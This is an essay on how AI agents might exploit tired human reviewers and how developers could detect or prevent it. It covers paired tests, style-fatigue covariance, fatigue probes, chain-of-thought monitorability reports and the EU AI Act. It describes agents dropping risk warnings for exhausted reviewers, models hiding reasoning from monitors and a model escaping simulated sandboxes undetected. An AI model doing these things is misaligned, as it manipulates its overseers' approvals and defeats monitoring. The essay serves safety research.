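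Fixed-form feedback replaces both "fine, go ahead" and "k" with the same click. A menu with four options, such as approve, refuse, test first and explain, passes at most two bits of information per reply. But forty approvals in a row still show that someone has reviewed forty requests, so the developer would also have to keep that history from the agent. The engineer could no longer write comments such as "wrong table". As a compromise, the interface could open a text box only when she refuses. She would still reveal something about her mood, but mostly when she is paying attention.

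In neutral rewording, a second model rewrites each evaluator's message before the agent reads it. A developer could check whether this works by training a classifier to guess from the rewritten messages how long the writer had been on duty. For physicians' notes, a classifier ranked about 60% of pairs correctly, and good rewording should bring that close to 50%, the rate expected by chance. Text by a language model scored as more tired than the physicians' own, but this would do no harm if everyone's messages looked equally tired. A greater danger is that the rewriter could turn "I suppose so" into "Approved", removing a doubt that a careful agent should act on. The rewriter also sees the original messages, so rewarding it for approvals would move the problem from the agent to the rewriter.

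Removing names, times and memory from what a model can access leaves it without a baseline for interpreting a terse reply. This is difficult to do thoroughly for an agent with a command line, which can read the clock or see from the project's history that the engineer has been saving changes since noon. The developer could instead have a separate process write the approval request, with access to the command and the test results but not the chat. The times are still worth recording in a log the model can't read, because auditors need them to find out whether verdicts change over a shift.

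Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. If the reviewer also decides when to look, the agent can't choose when to make its requests. However, a reviewer can miss a deletion among the other changes in a batch. Software outside the agent's control could list irreversible actions first, or hold them for a separate decision.

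Excluding voice and video may sacrifice convenience for little extra protection, since one audio model's estimates of how calm or excited speakers felt barely matched the speakers' own ratings. A transcript is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the words but leaves out vocal cues such as sighs.

### What hiding cues can't fix

Even perfect blindness leaves the average bias in the labels, which could make a model more soothing with everyone.

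Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that looks for this bias in a model's answers. The auditor uses 200 prompts, split equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each. A classifier then counts the sentences that validate the person's feelings (V) and those that redirect the person towards advice or resources (R). One of the measures is

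(V + 1) / (R + 1)

An answer with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.5. If strained evaluators have shaped the model, scores should be high on the prompts about distress and close to 1 on the neutral ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assume that a model trained simply to be warm would instead be warm on both kinds of prompt.

They acknowledge that this comparison can't identify the cause. A developer might want a model to give more validation to a grieving person than to someone asking about train times, and might have trained it to do so. The planned pilot, on three successive training stages of one open model, would show only whether the measures are reliable and whether they distinguish between kinds of prompt.

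A controlled experiment would be more informative. The same evaluators could compare the same kinds of answers under neutral and stressful conditions, which would directly measure how much strain shifts their preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest such a study but warn that it needs ethical review because it could retraumatise people.

Hiding cues also doesn't stop an agent from wearing an evaluator down with trivial requests. A cap on requests per hour would limit this without measuring the evaluator's mood.

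### Measuring strain without telling the model

A company can monitor how well its evaluators are coping and keep the results from the model. The simplest approach is to assume that people tire and schedule their work accordingly. Mitchell and colleagues list compulsory breaks, shifts that divide long tasks between several people, and rotation between work with and without AI. These measures apply whether or not a reviewer notices her own tiredness, but they may waste time in jobs where tiredness has little effect, as seems to have been true of the Swedish nurses.

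The company can test reviewers' attention directly by planting known mistakes in the agent's work. A reviewer who misses one gets a break, a change of task or retraining. How strongly a miss suggests fatigue depends on how well reviewers normally perform. Suppose a fifth of reviewers are tired, and that alert ones catch 90% of planted errors while tired ones catch 60%. One miss raises the probability that a reviewer is tired from 20% to 50%. Anthropic's paid testers, however, blocked a dangerous command only about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% late in one. If alert and tired reviewers caught planted errors at those rates, a miss would raise the probability to just 22%. Planted errors would then reveal little about any individual reviewer, but the low catch rates would show that the review process wasn't working.

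Software has to intercept the planted command so that it does no harm if someone approves it. The result must also stay out of the agent's context, because a missed error would be a very useful cue to the reviewer's state. It would show the agent that she isn't checking, whatever her reason.

Other measures use reviewers' ordinary work. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise, her attention may be slipping. Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting this data is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it in performance reviews. Reviewers would also have a reason to manipulate the figures, for example by leaving a request open while they do something else.

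A second review can catch bad decisions made under strain. A rested colleague would check irreversible commands before they run, and a tired annotator's labels before they enter the training data. The colleague should record a verdict before seeing the original one, to avoid being swayed by it. Some decisions by rested reviewers need a second review too, so that the company can distinguish the effect of strain from ordinary disagreement. Second reviews require extra labour, and the first reviewer may check less carefully if she knows someone will look again.

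### Why a model might need to know

If an agent can't tell that the engineer is exhausted, it won't know to help her. It would send its usual twelve-line request at midnight, when a considerate colleague would mention the unchecked billing system first and offer to wait. Mitchell and colleagues mention that an adaptive agent could assess a user's behaviour and adjust how it engages to reduce overload, and that "guardian agents" could watch for signs of failing oversight and alert or assist the reviewer.

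Hiding emotional cues from a model is often undesirable when it is talking with ordinary users. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement wants it to notice their grief, and may press thumbs up a minute later. The danger comes from combining emotional cues with a reward for approval, and a developer can remove either one. For a companion chatbot, it makes more sense to keep the cues and leave user ratings out of training. This wouldn't fully solve the problem, because other parts of training could still teach the model to seek approval.

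An agent could write its request for approval without seeing any cues about the evaluator's emotional state. A separate guardian system would see those cues, but it could only postpone the request, suggest a break, move the main risk to the top of the request or call in a second reviewer. Signs of strain could then add checks but never remove them. Developers would also have to avoid rewarding the guardian for approvals.

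If the guardian classified people correctly about 57% of the time, as the physicians' notes allow, and a fifth of reviewers were tired, three out of four suggestions to rest would go to alert people. Reviewers would soon ignore it. Basing the suggestions on hours worked might be less irritating. The system could also let reviewers ask for a shorter request, so that they know what has changed and why. The short version should still state which effects are irreversible and what the agent hasn't checked.

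### Testing with identical work

The most direct way to test for adaptation is to give a model the same work with different cues about the evaluator's state. Williams and colleagues did this informally when they showed their trained model versions of one user that differed only in character traits, and compared its replies and reasoning. The same method would work for cues that the evaluator is tired.

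An investigator could start with 200 agent tasks, each containing one risk that a reviewer needs to know about, such as the possibility that a billing system may still use a column. For each task, the investigator prepares two session histories with the same decisions in the same order. The reviewer writes full, correctly typed sentences in one history, while in the other the reviewer's replies shrink to "ok", "k" and "yse". The model then writes its next approval request in both.

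A person or model scores each request only on whether it names the risk. Length and warmth don't count, because a short, kind request can be tactful. The scorer sees neither session history, so they can't guess which request belongs to which version. The results might look like this.

| | Tired version names the risk | Tired version omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert version names the risk | 150 | 24 |
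| Alert version omits it | 6 | 20 |

The 170 tasks with the same outcome in both versions don't contribute to the difference. In the other 30, the model dropped the warning only for the tired reviewer 24 times and only for the alert one 6 times. The effect is (24 − 6)/200, or 9 percentage points. If the cues made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 experiments.

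A model's behavior also varies between runs, so the investigator should run the alert version twice to see how often the outcome changes by chance. A third version, in which the reviewer is just as terse but has explained that she just started work and is typing on her phone, would help identify which cue the model responds to. If the warnings disappear there too, the model is responding to terseness, not tiredness. The reviewer would be just as badly informed, but hiding the time of day from the model wouldn't solve the problem.

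To find out whether the change leads to unearned approval, the investigator can show both requests to rested reviewers who don't know about the experiment. If they approve the "tired" version more often, the missing warning affected their decisions. She could also test timing by giving the agent ten commands that it may run in any order and recording when it asks about the dangerous one.

Like standard tests of sycophancy, a paired test can miss such behaviour if it doesn't include the right cue. Evaluators outside Williams and colleagues' team would have had no reason to vary a user's favourite colour, for example. The team argues that investigators need to check a model on the kinds of input used in its training, which usually only the developer can do.

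### Tracking style over a shift

Companies could also look for adaptation in ordinary work, without choosing a cue in advance. Mitchell and colleagues propose a "style-fatigue covariance" analysis, which checks whether an agent's style changes as a reviewer shows more signs of fatigue. With F as hours on duty and S as the number of risks named in each request, the covariance is

cov(F, S) = average of (F − F̄)(S − S̄)

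where F̄ and S̄ are the averages of each. A negative value means that the agent names fewer risks as the shift goes on. S could also be length, density or how confident the wording sounds.

A negative value wouldn't prove adaptation, because evening tasks may carry fewer risks. Causation could also run the other way, with dense or overconfident requests tiring the reviewer. Comparing similar tasks would help with the first problem. Randomly assigning reviewers who are at different points in their shifts, and showing the agent only the assigned reviewer's replies, would help more with both. If the agent's style still varied with that reviewer's hours on shift, differences between tasks couldn't easily explain it.

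Mitchell and colleagues present the method as a new proposal and report no results from it. It would suit a large company with thousands of logged requests better than a single engineer, whose evenings are too few and too varied.

### Looking inside the model

Internal probes could show whether a model has detected that an evaluator is tired. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion vectors on twelve messages they wrote to imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone who had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. The matching vector generally responded strongly. A fatigue probe would need a similar test, using sessions in which the evaluator shows tiredness but never mentions it, and others in which the evaluator is terse for unrelated reasons.

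If the probe passed, the developer could remove the pattern it detects from the model's activations and repeat the paired test. A smaller gap in warnings would suggest that the model's representation of tiredness had contributed to the omissions. If the gap stayed the same, the model might be responding to "k" directly, which is why a probe that detects nothing is weak evidence of safety.

### Reading the model's reasoning

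Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. If an agent wrote that the engineer was too tired to reach the ninth line, that would be strong evidence of exploitation. The absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, and it became weaker still during 2026.

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which made it hard for them to hide anything there. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working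 as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the full results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), where they report that some of these properties had weakened faster than they expected.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), describes the main tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best result was on problems that would take about six. An agent probably needs far less thought than that to leave out a warning after the engineer types "k", so it could do so without writing anything about her.

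Recent models got better at omitting particular content from their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models omit content in normal use. An agent that had learned to exploit tired people would have no such instruction, but it might still leave the subject out of its reasoning because it never needed to write about it.

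Monitors that read only actions have limits too. In the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can do), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, but this offers little reassurance about a model that sends an ordinary request at a convenient moment, which isn't complicated.

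The same report says that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so a paired test with invented sessions could miss real adaptation. Investigators could make the test more convincing by using real sessions, with permission, and changing only the reviewer's replies.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect monitoring through reasoning to get harder as models improve.

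*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a possible remedy, an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. This stage requires no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. Nobody has tried it on adaptation to evaluators, where it might produce reasoning that includes the plan to make a short request but omits the observation that the reviewer seems tired.

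Investigators can also question the model afterwards. When Williams and colleagues confronted their trained model about its treatment of gameable users, it tended either to end the conversation or to "admit" that it had tailored its replies. It also reliably explained away harmful replies when asked to justify them, so a confession or denial from the model is weak evidence.

### What EU law allows

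The EU's AI Act limits how companies may measure their evaluators' emotions. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" to include any physical or virtual space where people work. The ban should therefore cover annotators who work from home.

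The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines also count keystroke patterns as biometric data, so the rhythm of the engineer's typing qualifies but the words she types do not.

| What a company infers | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| An engineer's anger, from her voice or face | Yes |
| Her stress, from her typing rhythm | Probably |
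| Her anger or stress, from the text of her messages | No |
| Her fatigue, from a webcam | No, because fatigue counts as a physical state |
| A customer's anger, from a phone call | No, but the system is "high-risk" and must meet other rules |

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) doesn't cover inferring emotions from text, because the guidelines limit it to systems that use biometric data. The article itself doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses it. The guidelines give the example, cited by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), of software that infers emotions from writing to set the tone of an article. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a judge could disagree.

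The ban exists partly because emotional expression varies "across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual", according to the Act's recital, quoted in Technology's Legal Edge (2025). That is just as true of writing as of faces and voices, and both people and models often identify emotions in text that the writer didn't report.

Excluding fatigue makes sense for the case legislators had in mind. CMS, another law firm, gives the example of systems that monitor pilots to prevent accidents. But fatigue is also the state that matters most for approvals. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the boundary between fatigue and emotion is hard to draw, since signs of fatigue can look like emotion and the guidelines don't specify whether a mood counts as an emotion.

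Lawyers also differ over whether the ban covers inferring intentions, such as predicting from the engineer's face that she is about to approve a request. Freshfields reads the guidelines as extending the ban to such inferences, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers this unclear. It's also unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function. This could matter for a voice agent that learned in training to react to irritated voices without being designed to.

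The exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, so a company couldn't use it to justify reading reviewers' emotions from their faces as a way to protect its database. The medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* says that when a system for analysing customers' emotions might also pick up employees', the company must have safeguards to prevent that.

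Breaks, planted errors and second reviews have a legal advantage over webcams and stress sensors because they need no biometric data. They still involve personal data, so data protection law applies. In 2022, before the AI Act became law, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, and a regulator could treat emotions inferred from text similarly.

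The Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques doesn't require biometric data, so it could cover an agent that exploits a tired engineer through text alone. A regulator would have to show that the agent's wording or timing had impaired the engineer's decision, and a single approved request would rarely be enough evidence.
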